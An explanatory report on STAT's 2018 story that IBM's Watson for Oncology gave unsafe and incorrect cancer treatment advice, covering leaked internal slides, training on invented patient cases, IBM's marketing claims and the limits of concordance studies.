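# STAT's 2018 report on unsafe cancer treatment recommendations by IBM's Watson for Oncology

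## The product, the leaked slides and what STAT reported

On 25 July 2018 the medical news site STAT published a story by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz about Watson for Oncology, a program IBM sold to hospitals to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The reporters had seen parts of two internal IBM slide presentations from the summer of 2017. In them Andrew Norden, a cancer doctor and then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, told colleagues that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has the full text of the story, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

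Watson was a household name. An earlier version had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM had since spent years advertising the brand with celebrities such as Serena Williams and Bob Dylan. By July 2018 the company counted 230 hospitals as users of the cancer product. Doctors outside IBM had criticised it before, but the criticism STAT reported came from a senior IBM physician, and managers had received it while the company was still signing up hospitals. Fortune covered the news two days after STAT, in Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018). Advisory Board covered it for hospital executives in *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, and its consultants treated the affair as an example of AI that vendors market too hard and deploy too early. Both articles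 relied on STAT's account and added no new documents.

### What a doctor did with the program

Jean Thompson, a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details and then clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". STAT's reporters watched the routine there in 2017 for an earlier investigation, which is still available in full as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The details included the features of the tumour, earlier treatments, other illnesses, organ function and how fit the patient was, which an oncologist would want anyway. The program listed 270 such attributes for breast cancer alone, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a study by a Bangkok hospital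 and IBM staff.

In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) timed data entry for Watson for Oncology at a Dutch university hospital, using invented colon cancer patients. The first case took ten minutes to enter, but after twenty cases the time had dropped to about a minute and a half. Once a case was entered, the program answered within seconds.

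Watson for Oncology returned a ranked list of treatments in three colours. Green meant recommended, yellow (orange or amber in some accounts) meant for consideration, and red meant not recommended. A patient could have several green options. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* that green options had strong evidence supporting them, yellow options were alternatives that a doctor might reasonably prefer, and red options had either strong evidence against them or a contraindication, meaning a condition in the patient that makes the treatment too dangerous. The program returned no treatments for cases it classed as out of scope, as happened with 15 of the 165 lung cancer patients whose records the group entered at a Beijing hospital.

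Clicking on a treatment option brought up supporting literature. The ranking of the options came from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York (MSK), and a separate search found the articles, though they looked like the reasons for the ranking. In the 2017 investigation, Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, said that when he asked about patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, the system suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally kept for patients whose cancer had. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and nothing on the screen showed why the system had suggested the drug.

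Doctors were always supposed to make the decision, but how much they relied on the program's list varied widely between hospitals. At Jupiter, STAT's reporters saw the program suggest a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. "It's fine," said one of them, Sujal Shah, who later added that the background articles had made him more confident in the choice. *Watson goes to Asia as hospitals use supercomputer for cancer treatment* (Swetlitz, 2016) reported that Amit Rauthan, in Bangalore, had consulted the program on about two dozen patients by August 2016. The program mostly confirmed his decisions, but for one stage 2 colon cancer patient he had expected to treat with chemotherapy, it favoured watching and waiting, and he came to agree. UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the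 program's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. Without sceptical oncologists like those in Florida, a bad green option would have faced hardly any scrutiny there.

### From the 2012 agreement to the first investigation

In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) agreed to build the tool. MSK announced plans to begin with lung, breast and prostate cancer, pilot the product with a few oncologists late that year and distribute it more widely in late 2013. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who led the work at MSK, pointed out that 85 percent of cancer patients are not treated at specialist centres, and that new findings can take years to reach the doctors who treat those patients.

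Progress was slower than that. When Jupiter signed up in early 2017, the product covered breast, lung, colorectal, gastric, cervical and ovarian cancer, according to the joint announcement in South Florida Hospital News. Prostate cancer, one of the original three, was not added until that June, according to IBM's press release *At ASCO 2017 Clinicians Present New Evidence about Watson Cognitive Technology* (2017). Kris told STAT that keeping the system current had been "a struggle".

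IBM kept selling the product in the meantime. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok had used it since December 2015, according to remarks by its chief medical information officer reported in MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. Swetlitz found that by August 2016, oncologists at six Indian hospitals had started using it and IBM planned to add 21 hospitals in China. Buyers paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they took. Adoption came later in the United States, where Jupiter was the first community hospital to adopt the system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Jupiter Medical Center Becomes First Community Hospital to Deploy Watson for Oncology* (2017). The system was to go live there in March 2017.

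STAT published its first investigation in September 2017. (The reprint is misdated 2016; Bio-IT World's *IBM Pitched Watson As A Revolution In Cancer Care. It's Nowhere Close* (2017) flagged the story on 6 September 2017.) The reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and concluded that the product was falling well short of what IBM had promised. Foreign doctors complained that its advice was biased towards American patients and practice. A Copenhagen hospital had dropped it after its oncologists agreed with only about a third of the suggestions. Korean researchers reported that their national insurance did not cover the treatment it recommended most often for breast cancer. Other users were pleased, including doctors in India and Taiwan who said it saved them time. The reporters could find no clinical trial of the product and no independent study of whether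 it worked. IBM's executives acknowledged that it was in its infancy and said it was improving fast.

Much of this could be seen as the ordinary difficulty of introducing an American product abroad. The 2017 story also did not establish what IBM's own medical staff thought of the advice, but the slides provided much more information about this.

### The Norden slides

Norden gave the two presentations on 26 June and 27 July 2017. IBM staff shared the slides widely with Watson Health managers at the time. STAT saw portions of both presentations. In its story, it did not explain how its reporters got them or specify which presentation several of the quotations came from. Norden left IBM in August 2017. When the reporters asked him about the slides a year later, he said he no longer worked there and could not discuss IBM or its business. In the statements STAT printed, neither IBM nor MSK disputed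 that the slides were genuine, and MSK's spokeswoman discussed their contents.

These are the main charges, as STAT quoted or paraphrased them:

- IBM's medical specialists and customers had come across multiple unsafe and incorrect recommendations, among them a drug that can cause fatal bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding severely.
- The recommendations were "often inaccurate", which raised "serious questions about the process for building content and the underlying technology".
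- MSK doctors had trained the system on too few cases, and on invented patients.
- MSK's advice departed in places from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which American oncologists use widely, and sometimes rested on an "unconventional interpretation of evidence".
- The product was slow to absorb new research and changes in treatment guidelines.
- IBM's studies of how often the program agreed with doctors had a design that made "negative findings unlikely".
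- As it stood, the system was unlikely to improve compliance with guidelines, costs or the quality of care.

Norden also proposed two fixes. IBM could train the system on more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, or start from standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and let MSK mark where its own practice differed. STAT could not establish whether IBM did either. The proposals suggest that the document was an insider's case to his managers for rebuilding a product he thought could be saved.

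Norden's public record fits that reading, though it makes him a more complicated witness. In December 2016 he praised the product on IBM's blog, in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, and called the results from hospitals "compelling". In another post he defended the agreement studies. After a cancer conference in June 2017, the month of his first presentation, he said in an interview published as Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?* that there was a "growing body of knowledge" that such tools were helping patients all over the world. He continued to praise Watson after leaving IBM for Cota, a company that compares patients with a database of how others fared and was already working with IBM on a joint product. In Black (2018), *Cota CMO Details Collaboration with IBM Watson Health*, he called the two firms' combined abilities "unsurpassed".

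Someone this invested in the product had little apparent reason to invent faults in it for an audience of its managers, so the slides are good evidence that the faults existed. They are weaker evidence of how large the faults were, because someone arguing for a costly change will reasonably choose the worst examples. Norden also suggested in the slides that the work with Cota could supply the real-world evidence the product lacked, and he joined Cota within weeks. Nothing in STAT's reporting indicates that the move influenced his criticism, but it is relevant to assessing it.

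### What customers and executives said

The harshest criticism in the slides came from a doctor at what STAT calls Jupiter Hospital in Florida, evidently Jupiter Medical Center. "This product is a piece of s—," the doctor told IBM executives. The doctor said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and in the hope that IBM would achieve its vision, but "we can't use it for most cases". If the system went live in March 2017 as planned, the doctor said this within five months of the hospital starting to use it.

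Jupiter was one of the product's public showcases. Its chief of oncology, Abraham Schwarzberg, told South Florida Hospital News that using it was "like getting a second opinion from the world's best brain". STAT does not name the doctor who complained, and colleagues in one department can honestly disagree about a tool. Shah, from the same hospital, gave a lukewarm "it's fine", which falls between Schwarzberg's praise and the complaint. Still, the complaint about marketing is specific and awkward for IBM, because a hospital that buys a product partly for publicity will tend to speak well of it whether or not its doctors find it useful.

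Norden also reported hearing doubts from his own colleagues. Some of IBM's developers and cancer doctors had told him privately that they considered the product "very limited".

Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, gave STAT a very different account in June 2017. She said physicians liked the product and had told her she would "have a revolt" if she took it away. Late that month, IBM (2017) published an upbeat blog post by its general manager for oncology and genomics on the momentum behind Watson's cancer work. In April 2018, John Kelly, the senior vice president whose division included Watson, said at an event that Watson for Oncology was "going fabulously".

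How damning the contrast is depends on when the executives spoke and what they had read. DiSanzo gave her interview in the same month as the first presentation, possibly before it, and the 2017 investigation found that some doctors did like the product. Kelly spoke about nine months after the second presentation, when Watson Health's managers already had the slides, although STAT does not report that he had seen them himself. IBM may have fixed some of the faults by then. Sales grew while the dispute was unresolved. More than 50 hospitals had agreements to use the product in September 2017, and IBM's figure the following July was more than four times that.

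STAT's reporters drew the broad conclusion that the software "often spit out erroneous cancer treatment advice", that the problems were "serious and systemic" and that IBM's executives knew about them. The wide circulation of the slides supports the last claim, at least for the managers who received them. The first two rest on the phrases "multiple examples" and, from Norden, "often inaccurate", neither of which is backed by numbers. The story doesn't give the number of recommendations that he or anyone else had checked, the share that were wrong, or the split between merely outdated and dangerous ones. The full slides may contain these figures. The published story describes only one bad recommendation, for the bleeding patient, in enough detail for an outside doctor to judge.

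## Synthetic cases and how they shaped the advice

Norden blamed most of the bad recommendations on the way MSK and IBM had trained the program. In his July 2017 presentation, he wrote of the "inadequacy of the training cases" and called those cases "synthetic".

Each synthetic case described a cancer patient who did not exist and the treatments the doctors would choose for that patient. According to STAT, MSK's doctors and IBM's engineers created the cases, and MSK said they had designed them to represent groups of patients the hospital really treated. Jana Eggers, who ran the AI company Nara Logics, called them "personas". Unlike an invented case, a real patient's record can include whether the tumour shrank, whether the patient had to stop taking the drug, and how long she lived.

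In machine learning, "synthetic data" now usually means data that a computer generates, often in bulk. A model fitted to real records can produce thousands of artificial ones with similar statistics, or a language model can write them. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, for example, uses short histories of pancreatic cancer patients, 30 written by each of three language models, to test a program that screens candidates for early drug trials. Doctors wrote Watson's synthetic cases, however, so the cases reflected their habits and blind spots.

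### How the doctors trained the program

STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer in 2017, and Scientific American reprinted their account. Five IBM engineers met with three oncologists, who specialised in surgery, radiation and drugs, to go through clinical scenarios and discuss which treatments should be green, orange or red.

One scenario involved a patient whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not seem to lengthen their lives. The alternative was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," but the doctors had to pick a colour anyway.

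The program then learned to reproduce choices like these. Training also involved rounds of correction. For breast cancer, IBM initially used more than 550 test cases, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019), a study by a New Jersey cancer centre, IBM and Cota. MSK's experts scored the options the program returned, and IBM fed the scores back in. The program's answer for a new patient was therefore in effect an estimate of what its trainers would have chosen.

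Norden said one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer. The 2017 investigation counted a couple of dozen doctors across the whole project, including three for bladder cancer. These figures don't quite match, but they all mean that a hospital in Bangalore or Florida was getting the opinions of very few people.

### Whether a few hundred cases were enough

By July 2017 IBM had trained the program on 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, the highest and lowest figures among eight cancers. STAT did not print the other six figures, so the total could have been anywhere from about 1,400 to 4,550. Norden complained that IBM and MSK had chosen the number of cases "without statistical input".

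The number of cases matters because each yes-or-no feature used to describe patients doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten features, such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes or whether the patient has kidney disease, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, more than the 635 lung cases. The program listed 270 attributes for breast cancer. Even if each were only a yes or no, the number of combinations would have 82 digits.

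No training set could cover every combination of patient features, but it doesn't have to, because a program that generalises finds a pattern in its training cases and applies it to new patients. If only three of ten yes-or-no features affect the choice of treatment, the program has to learn eight combinations instead of 1,024. If all ten matter, but each makes a drug more or less suitable regardless of the others, the program needs eleven numbers: a starting score and one adjustment per feature. A few dozen well-chosen cases might be enough to estimate them.

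This fails when one feature overrides the rest. Severe bleeding, for example, rules out a drug that can cause haemorrhage, however well everything else fits. A program can reliably apply this exclusion only if some of its training cases show it or someone writes it in as a rule. The lack of both might explain the recommendation for the bleeding patient in Norden's slides, but STAT did not report how the program arrived at it.

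Keikes and colleagues created 190 invented patients to test Watson on one decision, whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for stage I to III colon cancer. They had found 14 features that could affect the advice, and they held three of these constant to keep the job manageable. IBM had 106 training cases for all of ovarian cancer. Testing every path through a guideline is more demanding than training, so the comparison doesn't prove that 106 was too few. The standard way to find out is to hold some cases back, measure how often the program gets them right, and add more training cases until the score stops improving. Norden's complaint suggests that nobody had chosen the number of cases this way.

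### What was wrong with invented patients

The rest of the charge is that the cases were invented and the answers attached to them were a few doctors' preferences, so the program's advice reflected those preferences rather than evidence about which patients had done better. The first two claims come from Norden's slides, and he also contrasted the specialists' expertise with "guidelines or evidence". The conclusion, in the form STAT printed it, seems to be the reporters' own.

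MSK acknowledged that the cases were invented and defended the method. It said that the early training in 2014, while the product was still in development, had used real patients' cases, and that IBM then decided synthetic ones would work better. One reason was that treatment was changing so fast that old records often showed outdated care. The other was that a record shows only the treatment one patient received, while doctors writing a case can mark several as acceptable.

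Both reasons have some force. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, recalled that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week, after a conference presentation. Every record from before that week would have taught the program the old treatment. But invented cases also go out of date unless someone updates the answers, and Norden reported that the product was slow to take in new research, so IBM and MSK were getting little of whatever advantage the method had in principle.

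Another argument for invented cases, which MSK did not make in its statement, is that they can include unusual problems, provided the person writing them thinks of those problems. Keikes and colleagues point out that a run of consecutive real patients contains too many common cases and may entirely miss unusual ones, which are the ones where a doctor is likely to want help. A complication that affects one patient in fifty would turn up about twice in 106 real records, and there is a 12 percent chance that it would not turn up at all.

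So using imaginary patients does not invalidate the method. Jonathan Chen, who works on biomedical informatics at Stanford, told STAT he would want validation that the synthetic cases were representative. MSK and IBM had done some early testing on real patients. Kris, Gucalp and colleagues (2015) described one test, on 20 patients of two MSK lung cancer doctors, in *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System*. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* reported that in early results for lung cancer, the program matched MSK doctors' recommendations half the time, and in 16 advanced cases its green and yellow options included 88 percent of the treatments the patients got.

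These numbers are very small, and the patients came from the hospital that trained the program. The test may also have used an earlier version trained at least partly on real patients, since the 2015 abstract described the recommendations as reflecting MSK's "practice and historical cases". We therefore can't learn much from it about the invented cases that replaced them.

Developers would now have to provide much more evidence. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review that cites Watson as a warning, recommends testing a model first on the developers' own data, then on outside data, then prospectively at several hospitals, with monitoring after it goes on sale. It advises using synthetic data "judiciously". Under this advice, Watson's developers would have compared the invented patients with a real cohort and then tried the program at a hospital that had no part in the training,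 before selling it. These steps are still needed even though language models now make synthetic patients easy to produce. The TrialTriage researchers could produce 90 test patients with a few prompts, and they still presented their work as a proof of concept.

### Preferences and outcomes

MSK's doctors were frank about their influence. "It's a very unapologetic bias," said Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, who considered MSK's vast experience the next best thing to randomised trials. He said the trainers followed clinical evidence where it existed. A clinician writing for the blog Science-Based Medicine found this reliance on experience alarming, because long experience without trials can just as easily keep doctors using treatments that don't work. The critic also noted that MSK selected much of the literature the program displayed. Its doctors would tend to pick articles that supported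 the treatments they already preferred, so users could not treat that literature as an independent check on the program's advice.

McNamara and colleagues found a hint of this bias by accident. One of the three breast cancer specialists in their study had worked at MSK five years earlier, and she chose the program's green option in 84 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for the other two. With so few doctors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

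Real records would not have removed the problem, because they contain doctors' preferences too. A program trained on MSK's files would have learned what MSK's doctors prescribed. McNamara and colleagues also matched their 88 test patients to similar ones in Cota's database, which held almost 15,000 breast cancer patients treated by 214 oncologists. For 17 of the 88, Watson marked red the treatment that doctors had most often given in practice. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors needed help. It could equally mean that Watson was too narrow in some of these cases, and it is impossible to tell which by counting prescriptions. A large database does include many more doctors, so one person's habits count for less.

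Real cases also include outcomes, and the charge that the advice reflected "preferences and not evidence" is strongest on this point. STAT's 2017 investigation found that the training did not teach the program to consider whether patients lived or died. But the charge is too stark, since the doctors' preferences came partly from trials that had measured survival. The amount of evidence behind the advice must have varied between scenarios, with very little in the bladder cancer example. On the screen, a green option backed by a large trial looked the same as one that three people had agreed on.

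Learning directly from outcomes is also hard. Doctors give different treatments to sicker patients, so a drug can look deadly in the records because the people who received it were already dying. Lynda Chin, who had led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center, thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients were not very many for finding subgroups that respond differently.

Eggers asked about the invented patients, "Why do you do that when you have the real people?" MSK cited the speed and breadth of synthetic cases. Another possible reason, which MSK did not give, is that the real records were hard to use. Chin's team had spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read doctors' notes, which contained abbreviations and errors. In November 2017 MSK hired Cota to organise its historical records, and an MSK spokeswoman said that the insights in such files were often inaccessible because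 the data were "unstructured" and "disjointed".

### What IBM said about the data

A hospital could reasonably buy a program trained on invented patients if it knew they were invented, but IBM told the public that the program used data from past patients. On a product page dated 15 February 2017, it wrote that the program "analyzes patient data against thousands of historical cases". In about May 2018, IBM senior vice president John Kelly said that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

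If MSK's account is right, the product page was at best out of date. Real cases had played a part in 2014, and someone in marketing may have kept an old sentence. Kelly's statement is harder to defend, because "all" of the data is far more than a few hundred cases per cancer, and "results" implies that the program had data on how patients fared. He may have meant the Watson technology in general, which is how IBM explained an earlier remark by Deborah DiSanzo that "the sheer amount of data" took the bias out. But Kelly had also said that everyone involved needed to know what data the program had trained on.

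IBM's wording was sometimes less misleading. The Hospitalist, reporting on an Indian study of the program, mentioned "more than 1,000 training cases", which fits Norden's figures, though a reader would probably have assumed the patients were real. Even STAT's reporters, after watching the bladder cancer session, wrote that later sessions would use real MSK patients. Either practice differed between cancers, or people who had watched the training could still misunderstand it.

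Some customers thought Watson for Oncology drew on the experience of doctors around the world. A senior doctor at Jupiter said he described it to patients as "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, believed the program's database recorded how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best.

Nigam Shah, who studies medical data at Stanford, objected that the advice seemed to be the consensus of all MSK's experts when it came from "a small subset". He guessed that IBM had taken a calculated risk, staying within the marketing spin that people now tolerate, but said "it's not honest" because not everybody could spot the spin. His criticism holds even if the synthetic cases were excellent.

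### Norden's remedies and the promise of real data

Norden proposed two fixes. Adding more cases would have filled gaps and helped the program copy "MSK practice patterns" more faithfully, but it would have relied on MSK as much as before. Starting from standard guidelines would have replaced a few doctors' judgement with that of larger committees.

The 2017 investigation had already found a commercial weakness in local advice. Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok had customised the program, and Nan Chen, who managed it there, said the doctors saw little point in getting advice they had just trained Watson to give. He thought the customised version was far more useful to the hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists.

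On 25 July 2018, the day STAT published its story, Lisa Rometty, the IBM vice president in charge of the cancer products, told staff in a meeting that changes were coming. STAT obtained a recording. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds*, which summarised STAT's follow-up, IBM would add localised treatment advice and, for the first time, real patient data, while keeping MSK's advice as the base. A hospital official in Thailand said that a version with suggestions from the NCCN guidelines was also coming. "For the first time" seems to conflict with IBM's product page, and also with MSK's statement about 2014, unless it referred only to the version on sale. It was unclear how the program would use the patient data.

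IBM did part of this. By 2019 it was adding Cota's records to the screen, as McNamara and colleagues describe. A doctor could see, next to Watson's options, which treatments similar patients had received, at the same hospital and nationally, and what share were alive after one and three years. Norden, by then at Cota, co-wrote the study. The records gave doctors the outcome data that the training had lacked, but the study doesn't describe retraining Watson on them. It also can't show what the real data added, because the doctors saw Watson's options and Cota's data together.

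Suwanvecho and colleagues reported in 2021 that the program also incorporated the NCCN guidelines and could display them with each option. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* describes its knowledge base as derived mainly from those guidelines and MSK's expertise. Evidence of region-specific advice is harder to find. The Bangkok study still describes suggestions based on treatments available in the United States, and a set of training cases that served as the program's "ground truth". IBM had discontinued the product by July 2021, when Advisory Board (2021) reported on the retreat of Watson Health.

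## What made a recommendation unsafe or incorrect

Norden's phrase "unsafe and incorrect" could cover at least four complaints a doctor might have about Watson for Oncology's advice. The recommended treatment might be contraindicated for the patient, depart from the NCCN guidelines, or be outdated by newer research. It might also make sense in New York but not at the hospital using the program, where the drug might be unavailable or the insurer might refuse to pay for it.

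Only contraindicated advice is plainly unsafe. A specialist may have good reasons to depart from a guideline for an unusual patient. An outdated treatment is usually worse than the current one, but a good doctor would have chosen it a few years earlier. A treatment favored in New York that doesn't suit a hospital in Bangkok may even be better. The complaints also overlap, because when guidelines change, advice that followed the old ones becomes both outdated and a departure from the new ones.

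### The patient with severe bleeding

The one example STAT described in detail was dangerous. The patient was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended combination chemotherapy with bevacizumab (Avastin), a drug that stops tumours from growing new blood vessels.

Bevacizumab was an ordinary choice for lung cancer. The FDA, the US drug regulator, had approved it with two chemotherapy drugs as a first treatment for a large group of advanced lung cancers. It was a problem for this man because he was bleeding. The drug had a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, about holes in the gut wall, wounds that fail to heal after surgery, and haemorrhage. According to the warning in the January 2013 label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, severe or fatal bleeding occurred up to five times as often as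 usual in patients on bevacizumab. Doctors were not to give the drug to anyone who was bleeding seriously or had recently coughed up half a teaspoon or more of red blood.

The label also listed cases of serious or fatal bleeding in the lungs. Among patients who received bevacizumab and chemotherapy, this occurred in 4 of 13 with squamous cell lung cancer and 2 of 53 with other non-small cell types. It occurred in none of the 32 who had chemotherapy alone. The groups were small, but a man who was already bleeding heavily would presumably have faced a greater risk than most of these patients.

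The warning was in force when Norden gave his presentations. The drug benefits manager OptumRx (2016) mentioned it in a December bulletin, and The ASCO Post's *Bevacizumab Plus Chemotherapy in Advanced Ovarian Cancer* listed it again after the drug gained a new approval in June 2018. The box was removed from the label on 20 June 2019, according to OptumRx's *Mvasi (bevacizumab-awwb)* (2019), so anyone who checks Norden's example against a later label won't find it. The drug remained unsafe for a bleeding patient. The 2013 label is also confusing, because its "Contraindications" section reads "None" but its boxed warning includes an instruction to withhold the drug, which is a contraindication in the ordinary medical sense.

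Eric Topol, director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, said "Oy vey" when STAT told him about the recommendation. It is hard to think of circumstances in which it would have been right. STAT did not report several details that would help explain the error: the type of lung cancer, where the man was bleeding, whether the option was green or yellow, and whether anyone had entered the bleeding into the program. If the program had no field for bleeding, the fault was in the data form rather than the training, and IBM could have fixed it fairly easily. MSK said it believed the case came from IBM's testing. That matters for whether the advice harmed anyone, but it doesn't make the advice any better.

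### Departures from the guidelines

According to STAT, the presentation used the case of the bleeding man to illustrate a broader charge, that MSK's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines. His case makes such departures sound more dangerous than many of them would be, because a departure can be as mild as preferring one of two similar drugs. Hospitals were also paying partly for MSK's own judgement, which was bound to differ from a national committee's in places. But a doctor in another country who assumed a green option was standard American care had no easy way to know when it was MSK's preference instead. Norden proposed that MSK mark its own approaches within the system, which would have solved this problem.

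*Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists* (Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2019) provides the best measurement of these departures. Some of its researchers had IBM affiliations. The study used 1,977 cases from a Chinese cancer database, all involving patients with metastatic breast cancer or a high risk of recurrence. Ten oncologists each gave treatment advice on about 198 of the cases without seeing the program's options, and the program gave advice on all of them. The oncologists' advice followed the NCCN guidelines in 96 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for the program's advice.

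The program departed from the guidelines in roughly 350 cases, more than four times as often as Chinese doctors who had no special connection with American practice. This supports Norden's view, but the cases were difficult, and the study's summary doesn't separate harmless departures from dangerous ones.

Keikes and colleagues ran 190 invented patients with early colon cancer through Watson for Oncology. They gave a case a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that a guideline did not support, and an orange flag if Watson only listed it for consideration. They found no flags of either colour when they compared the advice with the NCCN guidelines, but 69 red flags (36 percent) and 96 orange flags (51 percent) when they compared the same advice with the Dutch guidelines.

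So a Dutch oncologist could truthfully report that most of Watson's advice on these cases included something the Dutch guideline did not support, while an American could report that none of it departed from the American guideline. The percentages don't apply to real patients, because the researchers designed the cases to cover every branch of the Dutch guideline, including rare ones. Even so, they show how much of the criticism from abroad could have come from mismatches between Watson's advice and local guidelines. They also make it unlikely that departures from the NCCN guidelines were equally common in every cancer the product covered.

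### What agreement with doctors could show

IBM's main public evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which the program's options included the treatment that doctors chose. These studies had no independent standard for the correct treatment, so a high figure did not show that the program's recommendations were correct.

The concordance figure doesn't show whether the program's recommendations were right. When the program and the doctors agree, they may both have picked the best treatment, which confirms what the doctors already knew, or they may share a mistake, and their agreement makes the doctors and IBM more confident in it. When they disagree, the program may have found a better treatment that the doctors missed, or it may be wrong, so following its advice could help or harm patients. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how patients fared, or at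 least to have someone independent judge the treatments.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the fellows, who were the least experienced doctors, agreed with Watson in 68 percent of cases, while the two more senior groups agreed in 54 and 49 percent. The fellows also followed the NCCN guidelines least often, in 93 percent of cases compared with 96 to 98 percent for the senior groups. Watson's concordance score therefore depended partly on which doctors it was compared with. The researchers cautioned, as The Hospitalist reported, that disagreement does not mean one treatment is correct and the other is not.

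Some customers did not find the measure very useful. The company MRDM was working with IBM to bring the program to Dutch hospitals. Its head of strategy, Vincent The, told STAT he wanted to know whether the program would "challenge us in our thinking", which a program can only do when it disagrees with the doctors.

The best-known concordance study came from Manipal Hospitals in Bangalore. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the program's options with the decisions of the hospital's tumor board, the specialists who decide together how to treat a patient. The board had considered 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and the program gave its options for the same cases in 2016. A case counted as agreement if the program marked the board's choice green or yellow.

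Watson and the board at first agreed in 73 percent of cases, according to MDedge's *It's elementary*, a report on an early version of the study. The board then reviewed the cases of disagreement again, without knowing which advice was Watson's, and agreement rose to 90 percent. In the published paper the final figure is 93 percent, with green options accounting for 62 percentage points and yellow options for 31.

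The second look was reasonable because treatments had changed since 2014, and it would be odd to mark the program down for recommending a newer drug. But the board reviewed only the disagreements, so the agreement rate could only stay the same or rise. Before that review, the board and Watson had agreed on 73 percent of cases, or about 466. If the board had also reviewed those and rejected Watson's options in one in ten, the final rate would have been about seven points lower. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, listed other limits, including that the study left out some breast cancers and that staff had to extract the data in the particular way Watson required. He also pointed out that the study had no data on whether agreement changed doctors' decisions or helped patients.

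Norden, a co-author of the paper, wrote on IBM's blog when the early results came out in December 2016 that the rise to 90 percent showed the program had kept up with the science. Agreement on metastatic cancers was only 45 percent, but he wrote that "Watson wasn't wrong", because in those cases doctors had often overridden well-reasoned advice to suit the individual patient. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, he also told a reporter that the study was not designed to show whether the machine or the doctors were right, but that the 90 percent figure still validated the system as useful. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* reported that when agreement on stomach cancer in South Korea came out at 49 percent the following June, he attributed this to differences between Korean guidelines and MSK's.

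Each of these explanations is reasonable alone, and the Dutch results show that differences between guidelines can matter a great deal. Together, though, they meant that high agreement counted in the product's favour while low agreement never counted against it. Norden made the same complaint in his slides that summer, telling colleagues that the design of IBM's studies made "negative findings unlikely". The Manipal study fits that description, though STAT did not report whether he named it.

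He also told them that sophisticated customers would want "robust prospective evidence" of the product's benefits, but advised against trying to get it straight away. He warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and at worst have "serious adverse business consequences". He knew the product well and had praised it in public, yet he expected that such a study might well fail, though his warning isn't evidence of how it would have turned out.

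Later researchers pooled the concordance studies but could not correct their flaws. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) covered nine studies with 2,463 patients. Agreement was 82 percent in the eight studies (1,807 patients) that counted both green and yellow options, but 53 percent across all nine when only green options counted. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of Watson, with results as far apart as 27.5 percent in one study of metastatic breast cancer and 96.7 percent in another of breast cancer patients who were to have chemotherapy before surgery.

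### Tests that graded the advice

A few groups judged the quality of the advice, beyond counting how often it matched doctors' choices. Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tried the program on 31 cases. One of the doctors said in a 2017 interview that the advice was "seriously flawed" in a third of them, acceptable but not quite what the hospital would do in another third, and in complete agreement with its doctors in the rest. He spoke of patients, but the cases seem to have been "virtual patients" created for the test.

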